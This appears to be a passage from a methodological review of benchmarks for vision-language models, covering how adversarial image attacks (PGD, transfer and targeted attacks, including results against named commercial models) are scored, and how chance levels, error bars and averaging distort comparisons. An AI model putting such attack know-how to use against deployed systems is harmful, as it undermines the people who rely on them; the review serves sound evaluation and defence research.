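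Their results with step-by-step reasoning are the best evidence for this view. Telling models to reason step by step helped nine of eleven resist language priors but lowered every model's counting score, so choosing a remedy by its overall hallucination score could do harm. They did not test the recommended training or checking methods. Prompting a model to reason also differs from training it to do so. Qwen3VL-32B-Thinking, which was trained to reason, scored 64.0% on dense counting, while the ordinary version fell from 66.9% to 58.3% when prompted to reason.

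Fine-tuning to repair specific skills gave weaker results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 120 examples of each of their eight modes and tested it on 30 more of each. Accuracy on open questions rose from 33.3% to 53.3% for position, but only from 20.0% to 26.7% for counting (two more correct answers) and from 13.3% to 16.7% for text (one more). Position did not improve on the yes/no version of the questions. The mode in which a model fails evidently doesn't predict how much training on that mode will help, though 30 questions per mode are too few to conclude much more.

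But ReactBench can't show that the cause of an error matters more than the skill being tested, because it gives each cause its own task. Reasoning may have helped because the errors came from language priors, or because the questions were about attributes. To separate the two, researchers would need to test the same task under different causes, as in MMDT's grid, but without a different selection of questions in each cell. They could start with Deng and colleagues' counting subsets. Models have to count both the legs on a three-legged cat and the symbols on a crowded canvas, but they are likely to make different mistakes on each. If step-by-step reasoning made the leg counts more accurate and the symbol counts less accurate, the cause would matter more than the skill.

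The cause of an error is also harder to establish than the skill being tested, which is clear from the question. A model that reports wheels under the edited skateboard may be relying on its expectations, or it may have mistaken a shadow for wheels. Zhou and colleagues looked for more specific causes in the models' written reasoning and used a language model to label the errors. In 13.2% of the errors on unexpected attributes, the tested model noticed the odd feature but then reasoned that the normal one must be present. In 49.8%, it stated what is usually true. These labels are useful clues, but a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

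For attacked images, running the model without the image would give more direct evidence. If the model gives the same wrong count under attack as it does with no image, the attack has probably hidden the bicycles and left the model to guess, whereas a new wrong count probably means the attack has made it see something that isn't there. A skill-based table would record both as the same counting error, but training against language priors would be a plausible remedy only in the first case.

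## One robustness score for many models: REVAL, MultiTrust and B-AVIBench

Researchers who compare dozens of models can rarely run a separate white-box attack on each one, and they can't attack most commercial models this way because the weights are secret. Many benchmarks therefore use a transfer attack, in which researchers alter each image once, using one or a few source models, and then show the same altered images to every model. These images usually do the most harm to models whose vision encoders are similar to a source model's, so a low score may reflect that similarity more than general weakness.

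### REVAL's three tests

*REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 open-weight models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its robustness questions came from Dysca, a set of 20 perception tasks such as recognising animals, landmarks and text. The clean, PGD-altered and corrupted image sets each had 28,217 questions, and the typographic attack set had 26,379. All the PGD images came from an attack on only the vision encoder of one model, InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL. The table shows the scores of seven models.

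| Model | Vision encoder | Clean | PGD | Drop | Typographic | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 71.40 | 30.28 | 41.12 | 64.71 | 6.69 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL (source) | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 66.54 | 32.95 | 33.59 | 52.09 | 14.45 |
| BLIP2-OPT-3B | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 39.54 | 30.62 | 8.92 | 37.26 | 2.28 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 58.46 | 56.62 | 1.84 | 52.96 | 5.50 |
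| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP ViT-L | 59.23 | 56.87 | 2.36 | 51.69 | 7.54 |
| GLM-4V-9B | EVA-02-CLIP-E | 82.09 | 80.72 | 1.37 | 52.09 | 30.00 |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 75.69 | 73.47 | 2.22 | 56.34 | 19.35 |

The paper gives these drops with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. InternLM-XComposer's "41.1%" is the difference between 71.40 and 30.28, a relative drop of 58%. GLM-4V's 30-point drop under the typographic attack is a relative drop of 37%. mPLUG-Owl2 had the smallest typographic drop, from 74.09 to 72.85, or 1.24 points and a relative drop of less than 2%.

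That last figure may be unreliable for two reasons. mPLUG-Owl2 also scores exactly 72.85 under image corruption, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. The typographic test also has 1,838 fewer questions than the clean test, so the two scores don't cover the same questions. If mPLUG-Owl2 had scored 19 points lower on the missing questions than on the rest, its true drop would be twice as large.

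Corruption changed no model's score by more than 2 points, and some models scored slightly higher. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that all the models are strongly robust to corruption. This conclusion applies only to the kinds and strengths of corruption in REVAL, because Saxena and colleagues found large losses under other kinds.

### Resemblance to the source

REVAL lists the encoder of every open model, so readers can check whether sharing an encoder with the source model matters. Of the eleven models that share it, ten lost between 7 and 41 points under PGD. The 14 models with a different or undisclosed encoder all lost less than 5 points. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues attribute this pattern to the shared encoder.

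Even within the group of ten, the size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness. Their clean scores ranged from 39.54 to 71.40, but under attack they all scored between 30 and 35, about what a model might score by guessing on a mixture of yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions. InternLM-XComposer had the largest drop because it had the highest clean score of the ten, while BLIP2-OPT-3B lost only 9 points because its clean score was already low.

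Three pairs of models in this group also have identical attacked scores. For example, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both scored 34.42 with Vicuna-7B as the language model, and both scored 31.77 with Vicuna-13B. With more than 28,000 questions, three exact matches are unlikely to be chance, so some of these scores may be wrong, but the general pattern doesn't depend on them.

The exception is MiniGPT-v2, which is listed with the same encoder but lost only 1.84 points. It may take images at a different size, which could disrupt a computed perturbation, but the paper doesn't discuss this case. GLM-4V and Emu2-Chat use a later encoder from the EVA family and also lost less than 2 points. So a related encoder isn't enough for the attack to transfer well, and the same encoder may not be enough either.

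The choice of source affects the overall ranking too. REVAL's overall score is the plain average of eleven scores, including accuracy under PGD and scores for bias, safety and privacy. InternLM-XComposer scores 52.95 overall, just below LLaVA-1.5-13B at 53.96. If the source had used another encoder and InternLM-XComposer had lost 3 points instead of 41, its overall score would have been about 56.4. A source with LLaVA's encoder would probably have lowered LLaVA's score.

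A direct test would repeat the attack with images computed on several source models and compare each tested model's results across them. *REVAL* used only one source model, but the adversarial part of MMDT used three, and nearly all of LLaVA's loss there came from images computed on a closely related model. Publishing a score for each source, or leaving out images computed on a model with the same encoder as the one being tested, would be more informative than one combined score.

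GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 2 points each, but nobody outside OpenAI and Google can check their encoders. The small losses may mean that the two models resist attacks well, or only that they are unlike InstructBLIP.

### MultiTrust: a stronger transfer attack on captions

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports very different results from a different transfer attack. It tested 21 models, four of them proprietary, on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Two of the tasks use optimised images, and both ask the model to describe a picture of a simple object. The untargeted attack is meant to stop the model from naming the object, and the targeted attack is meant to make it name a different one.

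Under the untargeted attack, most models' accuracy fell from more than 90% to below 20%. Under the targeted attack, over half of the models, including the commercial Qwen-VL-Plus, named the attacker's object in more than 50% of cases. In REVAL, by contrast, performance barely changed for most models with an encoder unlike the source's. MultiTrust used a newer method designed to transfer between models, whereas REVAL used plain PGD on one encoder. Naming the main object is also the kind of task that whole-image attacks disturb most, as Cui and colleagues found.

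CogVLM and InternVL-Chat withstood the attack much better than the other open models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to the two models' unusual and larger encoders, which make it harder for the altered images to transfer. They add that this protection can disappear once such encoders are among the source models. The two models' good scores therefore apply to an attacker who hasn't included such encoders. The closed models that did well may also have unusual encoders, or filters that remove noise before the model receives the image.

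Each of the two tasks has only 100 images, so a model that names 50 objects correctly could easily have named 40 or 60 in another sample. MultiTrust combines these tasks with a third, an attack on written text, to rank models on adversarial robustness. The ranking doesn't show whether a model would still count, read or locate objects correctly in an attacked image.

### B-AVIBench: a separate attack on each model

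In *B-AVIBench*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) avoided transferring attacks between models because they saw no source model that would suit every target. Their attack runs directly on the tested model and needs only its written answers. It adds noise until the answer scores zero, then searches for smaller changes that keep the score at zero. This method gives no model an advantage for being unlike a source model, but it needs many more answers. With 2,550 questions, 14 open models and up to 1,500 queries per question, it could need over 50 million answers, compared with about 730,000 for REVAL's PGD test. GPT-4V and Gemini were too restricted for this attack, so the researchers tested them only for social bias, on unattacked images.

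They report the attack success rate separately for five capabilities. The next table compares two models with nearly the same average.

| Capability | Typical content | LLaVA-1.5 | PandaGPT | Mean of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Classification, counting | 40% | 65% | 57% |
| Visual knowledge | Text reading, captions | 10% | 63% | 43% |
| Visual reasoning | Questions about scenes | 44% | 51% | 57% |
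| Commonsense | Colours, shapes, materials | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Object hallucination | Objects that may be absent | 83% | 11% | 55% |
| Average | | 42% | 43% | 50% |

On these figures, LLaVA-1.5 is the better choice for reading text and PandaGPT is the better choice for checking whether an object is present, though their average scores are tied. The tie also depends on giving each capability equal weight, although there are 950 images for visual knowledge and only 150 for hallucination. Weighted by the number of images, the success rate would be about 32% for LLaVA-1.5 and 53% for PandaGPT.

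The five capabilities are still broad. Counting shares a category with image classification, and text reading shares one with captioning, so the table doesn't show how well counting or text reading alone withstands attack.

The scoring rule may also explain part of the difference between capabilities. An attack counts as successful only if the score falls to zero. One wrong word is enough to do that on a yes/no question, but a damaged caption or a partly misread receipt may still earn some credit. This could be why attacks on five of the 14 models succeed at most 13% of the time on visual knowledge and much more often elsewhere.

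A low attack success rate can also come from a model that ignores the image. OpenFlamingo was the most robust model overall, and the attack succeeded on only 1% of its hallucination questions. The social bias tests also use yes/no questions. On these, OpenFlamingo got 99 to 100% right where the expected answer was "yes", but at most 9% right on questions about race and gender, where the expected answer was apparently "no". This suggests that it says "yes" to almost everything. If it does the same on the hallucination questions, noise can't change its answers.

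The original LLaVA had no success rate for hallucination because it scored zero on those questions before the attack. The results table lists its average as 51%, which seems to count the missing value as zero. The ranking implies 63%, the average of the other four capabilities. Neither figure can be compared with an average over all five.

B-AVIBench has no fixed perturbation budget, so the success rate has to be read together with the amount of noise. Zhang, Shao and colleagues measure this as the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked images at 224 by 224 pixels:

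distance = √( Σᵢ δᵢ² )

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel value i. With the better of the two methods for shrinking the noise, the average distance was 3.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of about 2/255 per value, although some values may change much more. For LLaVA-1.5, successful attacks needed a distance of 8.49 on hallucination questions but only 0.19 on visual knowledge questions, although attacks on visual knowledge rarely succeeded.

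Averaging over kinds of image damage would hide even more. MiniGPT-4 tied for first in resistance to corruption, losing about 7% of its score, but came last under the optimised attack, which succeeded in 91% of cases.

### When a hallucination score combines three tests

Averaging causes similar problems on clean images. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues average three measures to get REVAL's hallucination score: accuracy on POPE, the share of objects in a caption that are really in the image, and the share of free answers without a hallucination. BLIP2 with FlanT5-XL scored 65.65 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 66.86, although BLIP2 hallucinated in 54.4% of its free answers and Gemini in 25.3%. Their scores were close because BLIP2 wrote very short captions, which leave little room for invented objects.

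Even when questions test the same ability, a model can do well on some and badly on others. Gemini answered 82.33% of POPE's yes/no questions about objects correctly, but it hallucinated in 61.2% of its free-form answers to questions about existence. GPT-4o had nearly the same POPE accuracy, 83.97%, but hallucinated in only 24.4% of its free-form answers to the existence questions.

*REVAL* reports eight types of hallucination separately, including counting, text reading and spatial relations, but only on clean images. For attacked images, its charts show the six best models overall on the 20 Dysca tasks, which include text reading but not counting or spatial relations. None of the six has the source's encoder, so the charts omit the models that the attack damaged most.

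### Closed models in 2026

Recent studies of closed models mostly use targeted transfer attacks. These attacks alter a source photograph so that a model describes an unrelated target photograph instead. The success rate is the share of source-target pairs for which the description fits the target closely enough.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the most recent results, with 1,000 pairs for each of five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The new attack succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%, so testing with only the earlier attacks would have made Luna seem far more robust.

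OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since announced GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, but there seem to be no comparable results for these models yet.

A newer version of a model isn't necessarily more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) draws this conclusion from an attack that succeeded in 69.20% of cases on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7. Many things may have changed between the versions, so the higher rate doesn't show that Claude 4.7 is weaker in general. For example, a new encoder could be more similar to the attack's source models.

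A better attack also doesn't help equally against every company's models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that its attack improves on an earlier one most against Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and less against GPT and Gemini models. In the October study of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the gain was largest on the GPT models and smallest on Claude. A ranking of companies based on one attack could therefore change with a different attack.

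Comparing these rates with GPT-4o's loss of 2.22 points in REVAL doesn't show that closed models have become weaker, because the attacks and the task are different. A model that describes the wrong scene may still answer some questions about the original scene correctly. These success rates also don't separate counting, reading or spatial relations.

Closed models also change without notice. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) advises researchers to keep the image pairs, random seeds, model version, settings and raw answers, and warns that results may not be reproducible even with a named version and a fixed scoring prompt. It says its success rates apply only to the models and settings tested.

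### Language models as judges

Descriptions have no answer key, so many studies use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* uses a small model, Granite-4.0-micro, to check whether two one-sentence descriptions mean the same thing. A targeted attack succeeds if the description of the altered image matches the target, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it no longer matches the description of the original.

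A model can look robust by one of these two criteria and vulnerable by the other. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the targeted attack succeeded in 2.0% of cases on Phi-3.5-Vision and 41.15% on Granite-Vision. The untargeted attack succeeded in 93.0% of cases on Phi-3.5-Vision and 99.79% on Granite-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision almost never described the target, but it also rarely described the original correctly.

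The untargeted success rate needs a control, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph may mention different things. Researchers could have the judge compare descriptions of the clean image with descriptions of a copy with random noise added. If the judge called 10% of those pairs different, a 93% success rate would include some cases where the attack had no effect.

Other studies use a graded similarity score and a threshold. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.3 in its tests of defences. Some of its examples are clear successes, such as an altered photograph of a pizza that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described in terms of elephants. In a less clear example, the models described a bird with metallic or scissor-like features, and whether that counts as a successful attack depends on the judge and the threshold.

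Comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings helps, but the comparison has to test how well the judge decides whether an attack succeeded. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4's ratings and people's on a sample of answers. A judge that rated every answer slightly too high could have the same correlation and still count many failed attacks as successes.

Repeated runs don't reveal this kind of error. The success rates judged by Granite varied little over four runs, with a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points for targeted attacks, but mistakes that the judge repeats in every run don't increase that deviation. Such mistakes matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of failed attacks, a true success rate of 2% would be measured as about 7%, while a rate of 67% would rise only to about 69%.

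## How to compare clean and attacked accuracy across tasks

Whether an attack harms one task more than another can depend on how researchers calculate the drop in accuracy. The table compares InstructBLIP's POPE results from the earlier example with its results on TextVQA. Cui and colleagues used the strong version of APGD for both.

| | POPE (objects, yes/no) | TextVQA (reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.83% | 35.23% |
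| Attacked accuracy | 52.00% | 20.10% |
| Absolute drop | 30.8 points | 15.1 points |
| Relative drop | 37% | 43% |
| Loss above chance | 94% | 43% |

The last row is one minus chance-corrected retention, with a chance level of 50% for POPE and zero for TextVQA. The absolute drop was twice as large for the object questions as for reading, but the relative drop was slightly smaller. After chance correction, the object questions lost almost all of their above-chance accuracy, while reading lost less than half.

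### Choosing a measure

The absolute drop is useful for estimating how many more wrong answers per 100 questions an attack would cause in practice. The relative drop is the net share of correct answers lost.

Of the three measures, only the loss above chance is suitable for comparing tasks with different answer formats, because the format limits how large the other two can be. If an attack leaves InstructBLIP guessing on POPE, accuracy falls to 50%, a relative drop of only 40%. The observed drop of 37% is close to that limit. On TextVQA, the relative drop could have reached 100%. Correcting for chance also brought the loss on yes/no questions level with the loss on number questions in QAVA's VizWiz test.

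Comparing error rates instead of accuracies gives yet another result. InstructBLIP's error rate rose 2.8-fold on POPE, from 17.17% to 48.00%, but only 1.2-fold on TextVQA, from 64.77% to 79.90%. This ratio depends heavily on the clean error rate, since a model whose error rate rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%, still answers 95% of questions correctly.

The corrected result is only as accurate as the chance levels it assumes. The loss on TextVQA would match the 94% on POPE only if guessing scored about 19% on TextVQA, which seems unlikely for questions about names and numbers on signs. The 50% chance level for POPE may also be slightly off. In the random split, absent objects will often be rarer than present ones, so a model could beat 50% by saying "yes" to common objects. If that strategy scored 55%, InstructBLIP's 52.00% under attack would be below chance.

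### Measuring the floor without images

Running a model without images gives a measured floor in place of these assumptions. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested several commercial models this way in *Mirage*. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, nearly twice the 25% expected from random guessing, even though the makers of MMMU-Pro had tried to remove questions that text-only models can solve.

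With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0%. If an attack lowered this to 60%, the model would have lost 31% of its accuracy above a floor of 25%, but 57% of its accuracy above the measured floor. The second figure is higher because the measured floor includes accuracy that the attack cannot remove, which comes from the question, the answer options or leaked test questions in the model's training data.

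The floor, a model's accuracy without the image, depends on how the prompt is worded. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the MMMU-Pro questions without their images, once as if the images were there and once with a note that they were missing and an instruction to guess. The model did better without the note in 23 of the 30 subjects and worse in five. The prompt without the note is the closer match for attack studies, where the model isn't told that its image is damaged.

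Some models may decline to answer when the image is missing, which would put the floor too low. A researcher can avoid this by pairing each question with a plain grey picture or a photograph from another question. The photograph also resembles a successful attack more closely, because it gives the model visual content that is wrong for the question.

Floors differ between models too. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the test questions, it beat the average radiologist and every commercial model they compared it with. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may therefore have a much higher floor than one that wasn't.

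Accuracy floors, the scores models reach without the image, also differ between categories. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the accuracy gained from images ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains. One average floor for all ten would hide most of the damage in some domains and exaggerate it in others. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models tested answered correctly without the image. This figure can't serve as a floor because it pools the successes of all five models, and any single model would score lower.

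Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, instead of subtracting a floor. With three models, it removed about 75% of MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 led Gemini-2.5-Pro by 76.0% to 68.0% on the full set but trailed it by 67.1% to 68.2% on the remaining questions.

Much of this deletion would happen by luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions. With yes/no questions, the figure would be 88%. The remaining questions are also unusual, because the models' best guess from the text is wrong on all of them.

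MicroVQA, for example, is a set of five-option questions about microscope images. Images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 43.8% to 61.5% on the full set, but it scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Subtracting a floor keeps all the questions and is better for comparing losses between tasks.

### A low starting score

A model that gets few answers right before an attack can lose only those few, so its absolute drop in accuracy tends to be small. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 VQAv2 questions. They used PGD with the models' own gradients and perturbation budgets up to 255/255.

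| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Drop in points | Relative drop | Llama accuracy | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | – | – | 42.8 | – | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 8% | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 10% | 33.0 | 9.8 | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 12% | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 23% | 37.4 | 5.4 | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 41% | 31.4 | 10.2 | 25% |

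(Llama's clean score in the last run was 41.6%, so its drop there starts from that figure.)

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in this test because its accuracy fell by fewer percentage points, especially at the two largest budgets. But at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, Llama had the larger relative drop, meaning it lost a larger share of its correct answers than LLaVA. Chance correction doesn't work for Llama because its clean score of 42.8% is slightly below the 43.01% that the question-only model of Goyal and colleagues reached on VQAv2. By that baseline, the images added nothing to Llama's clean accuracy that an attack could remove.

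Llama's clean score probably doesn't reflect its ability, since Meta reports 75.2%. Fox and colleagues suspect the prompt format, the image processing or the generation settings. They argue this matters little because they were interested in the change under attack, but a fault in the set-up also shrinks that change.

Suppose the model could answer 75.2% of the questions correctly, but a formatting fault spoiled a random 43% of those answers, reducing measured accuracy to 42.8%. The fault would also make the measured drop 43% smaller, so the 9.8-point drop at 8/255 would be 17.2 points in a working set-up. The relative drop would be 23% in both cases, which makes it the better measure for this kind of fault. It is safest to fix the set-up before attacking the model.

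The two largest budgets allow attacks that are not subtle. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle by moving every pixel value to the middle of the range. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture. A good attack at either budget must therefore lower accuracy at least as much as a grey rectangle would. LLaVA still scored 67.4% at 128/255. If it scores lower than that on grey rectangles, the attack was weaker than erasing the photograph. Fox and colleagues did not measure accuracy on grey rectangles.

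Other details also suggest that the search was weak. The attack took only 5 steps at 2/255 and 30 at 255/255, ran at half precision, and has a published formula that includes the question but not the correct answer. At 2/255 it left LLaVA-1.5-13B with 80.4%, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues cut the 7B version to 2.9% at the same budget. A weak attack can create differences between models, just as a weak attack created a gap between reading and general questions that disappeared under a stronger one.

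Fox and colleagues also scored leniently, accepting an answer if it matched any human answer or if either text contained the other. Under that rule, "1" counts as correct when the human answer is "12", so some damage to counts and numbers would go unnoticed.

### Scoring only the questions answered correctly before

Attack success rates don't fully correct for different starting scores. They usually leave out the questions that a model got wrong on clean images, but some of its correct answers were guesses, and the number of correct guesses depends on the question format.

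A yes/no task and a reading task might each have 1,000 questions, of which a model can work out 600 from the images. On the yes/no task, it guesses the other 400 and gets 200 right, so its clean accuracy is 80%. On the reading task, it gets the other 400 wrong and scores 60%. The next table shows what happens if the model makes a fresh guess whenever it can't tell the answer from the image.

| Effect of the changed image | Success rate, yes/no | Success rate, reading | Loss above chance, both tasks |
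|---|---|---|---|
| No useful information lost | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the 600 answers lost | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| All 600 answers lost | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the attack does no harm, but half of the 200 lucky guesses are wrong the second time, which gives a success rate of 100/800. An equal number of wrong guesses become right, so accuracy stays at 80%, but the success rate doesn't count them. In the other two rows, the model looks more robust on the yes/no task than on reading, because a model reduced to guessing is still right half the time on yes/no questions. The loss above chance is the same for both tasks in every row.

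A control run can show how many answers change without an attack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs a null test by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For image attacks, the control could be a second run on the clean images or a run with random noise of the same size as the attack. If noise changes 12% of the correct yes/no answers, an attack success rate of 15% is weak evidence that the attack works.

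Attack success rates are also hard to compare between models, because each model answers a different set of questions correctly. Suppose model A answers 500 easy and 300 hard questions correctly, and model B answers only the 500 easy ones. An attack that spoils 10% of easy answers and half of hard ones succeeds on 25% of A's correct answers and 10% of B's. Yet the models are equally robust on the easy questions, and A still gives more correct answers under attack, 600 against 450. The success rates would match if the researcher counted only the questions both models answered correctly.

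### How much a score can vary by chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions someone could ask, and a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for language models. If each of n separate questions is either right or wrong and the accuracy is p, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n ).

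With 500 questions and 30% accuracy, this gives 30 ± 4.0 points. When answers can earn partial credit, as in VQAv2, the variance of the scores replaces p(1 − p), which usually makes the interval a little narrower.

Clean and attacked scores come from the same questions, so the interval for the drop should use the change on each question. Miller recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of an image. If a is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and b the share that go from wrong to right, the drop is a − b, and its 95% interval is

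(a − b) ± 1.96 √( [a + b − (a − b)²] / n ).

Suppose that accuracy on 500 questions falls from 60% to 50%, with 12% of answers going from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The paired interval for the drop is 10 ± 3.2 points, compared with 10 ± 6.1 if the two scores are treated as unrelated. Pairing narrows the interval less when many answers change in both directions. If 25% became wrong and 15% became right, the drop would still be 10 points, but the paired interval would widen to ± 5.5 points.

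Fox and colleagues give a margin of 3 to 4 points for their accuracies but no intervals for the drops. Llama scored 5 points higher at 128/255 than at 4/255. This looks like a failed search, but chance could also explain it, because without the results for each question, the interval for the difference is about 5.9 points either way.

A claim that one task is more fragile than another needs an interval for the difference between their accuracy losses. If counting lost 10 ± 3.2 points and spatial questions lost 14 ± 3.2, both losses are clearly above zero, but the 4-point difference between them is within its margin of error of √(3.2² + 3.2²) = 4.5 points. This calculation assumes that the two tasks use different images. Detecting a true 5-point difference 80% of the time would take about 820 questions per task, if answers change as often as in the paired example.

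Several questions about one image give less information than the same number of questions about separate images, because an attack on the image may spoil all the answers together. With m questions per image and an average correlation r between their scores, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). QAVA's main test had 1,600 questions on 32 images. Its score under attack was 44.85%, with a margin of 2.4 points if the questions are treated as independent. If r were 0.1, the margin would be 5.9 points.

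Miller found that corrections of this kind can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the error is 50% too small, a stated margin of 4 points should be 8.

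None of these intervals accounts for the strength of the attack. Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of accuracy under the attack used, but a better search could still bring that accuracy close to zero.

### Testing many categories

Benchmarks often divide their results into a dozen or more categories, and readers look for the ones that stand out. If a researcher tests 12 categories at the 5% level and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false finding is

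1 − 0.95¹² = 46%,

provided that the tests are independent. Categories that share images are not independent, and the chance could then be anywhere from 5% to 60%.

Comparing every category with every other makes this worse, because 12 categories form 66 pairs. At the 5% level, about three of those pairs would differ "significantly" by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 12 tests would have to pass at 0.42%. It is strict, and it works even when the tests are related. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, combines such corrections with paired and clustered intervals, all long-established methods.

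The same effect distorts rankings, even when nobody runs a statistical test. If an attack lowered true accuracy by 10 points in all 12 categories and each measured drop had a standard error of 1.6 points, the smallest measured drop would on average be about 7.4 points and the largest about 12.6. The difference between the "most robust" and "least robust" abilities would then be noise. Small categories are especially likely to rank first or last because their scores vary most.

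A researcher can avoid most of this by choosing the comparison before running the attack. A study designed to compare counting with spatial relations needs only one test. The researcher can still draw ideas from the other categories but should then check them on new questions.

### Averages over categories

Two models can rank differently depending on whether you average accuracy over all questions or over categories. The table shows a hypothetical example of accuracy under attack.

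| Model | Counting (900 questions) | Spatial relations (100 questions) | Average over questions | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| B | 45% | 60% | 46.5% | 52.5% |

Model A has the higher average if every question has equal weight, and model B does if the two categories have equal weight. The first average makes sense if users ask nine counting questions for every spatial one, but the sizes of benchmark categories usually reflect which questions were easy to collect. The second treats the two abilities equally, but lets 100 questions determine half the result. If the table includes both category scores, readers can apply their own weights.

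Scores also have to be corrected for chance before they are averaged across tasks, because the average of a yes/no score and a reading score has no single chance level. For InstructBLIP on POPE and TextVQA, averaging the raw scores gives 59.03% before the attack and 36.05% after it, a relative drop of 39%. Correcting each task for chance and then averaging the two losses gives 68%.

CIDEr, the caption score, can't be meaningfully averaged with accuracy because its scale is arbitrary and can change which model ranks first. Suppose that, under attack, model A has a CIDEr of 60 and an accuracy of 30%, while model B has 40 and 45%. The averages are 45 and 42.5, so A leads. On a CIDEr scale one tenth as large, the same CIDEr scores would be 6 and 4, the averages would be 18 and 24.5, and B would lead. Relative drops in CIDEr don't depend on the scale, but a 50% drop doesn't mean that half the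 descriptions are wrong, so caption results belong in a separate column.

### One ability in several question formats

A category score may depend on how the questions are asked. *Evaluating and Advancing Multimodal Large Language Models in Perception Ability Lens* (Chen, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduces AbilityLens, a benchmark that combines questions from 11 existing benchmarks to test six abilities, including counting, text reading and position. AbilityLens uses only clean images, but its method addresses two problems that also arise under attack.

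The first is the difference in chance levels. Chen and colleagues rescale each score before combining them:

corrected score = (score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline).

The baseline is the chance level, which is set to zero for open answers, including counts. After correcting for chance, the best of 18 models scored 86.1% on text reading but only 56.8% on counting, so tasks can start from very different accuracy levels.

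They then combine the parts, weighting each by its number of questions. Of the 1,759 counting questions, 1,223 are multiple-choice questions from SeedBench. The 60 true/false questions and 150 open ones hardly affect the total, so the counting score depends mostly on SeedBench.

A model may also do well in one format and badly in another. For each part of an ability, Chen and colleagues calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average of the 18 models. The spread of these values across the parts is the model's stability score, and a lower score means more consistent results. LLaVA-OV-72B had the highest counting accuracy but a stability score of 97, while Qwen2-VL-7B had a counting accuracy of 51.0% and the best stability score, 44.

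The measure can't isolate the effect of format, because the parts also differ in source and difficulty. Each part counts equally toward the spread, however few questions it has. One part of the text-reading test has only 40 questions, so an accuracy of 80% on it has a margin of error of 12 points either way, which could make a consistent model look unstable. A model that is equally poor at everything would get an excellent stability score. Some of the published averages also appear one row too high in the results table, so only the scores for individual abilities are safe to use.

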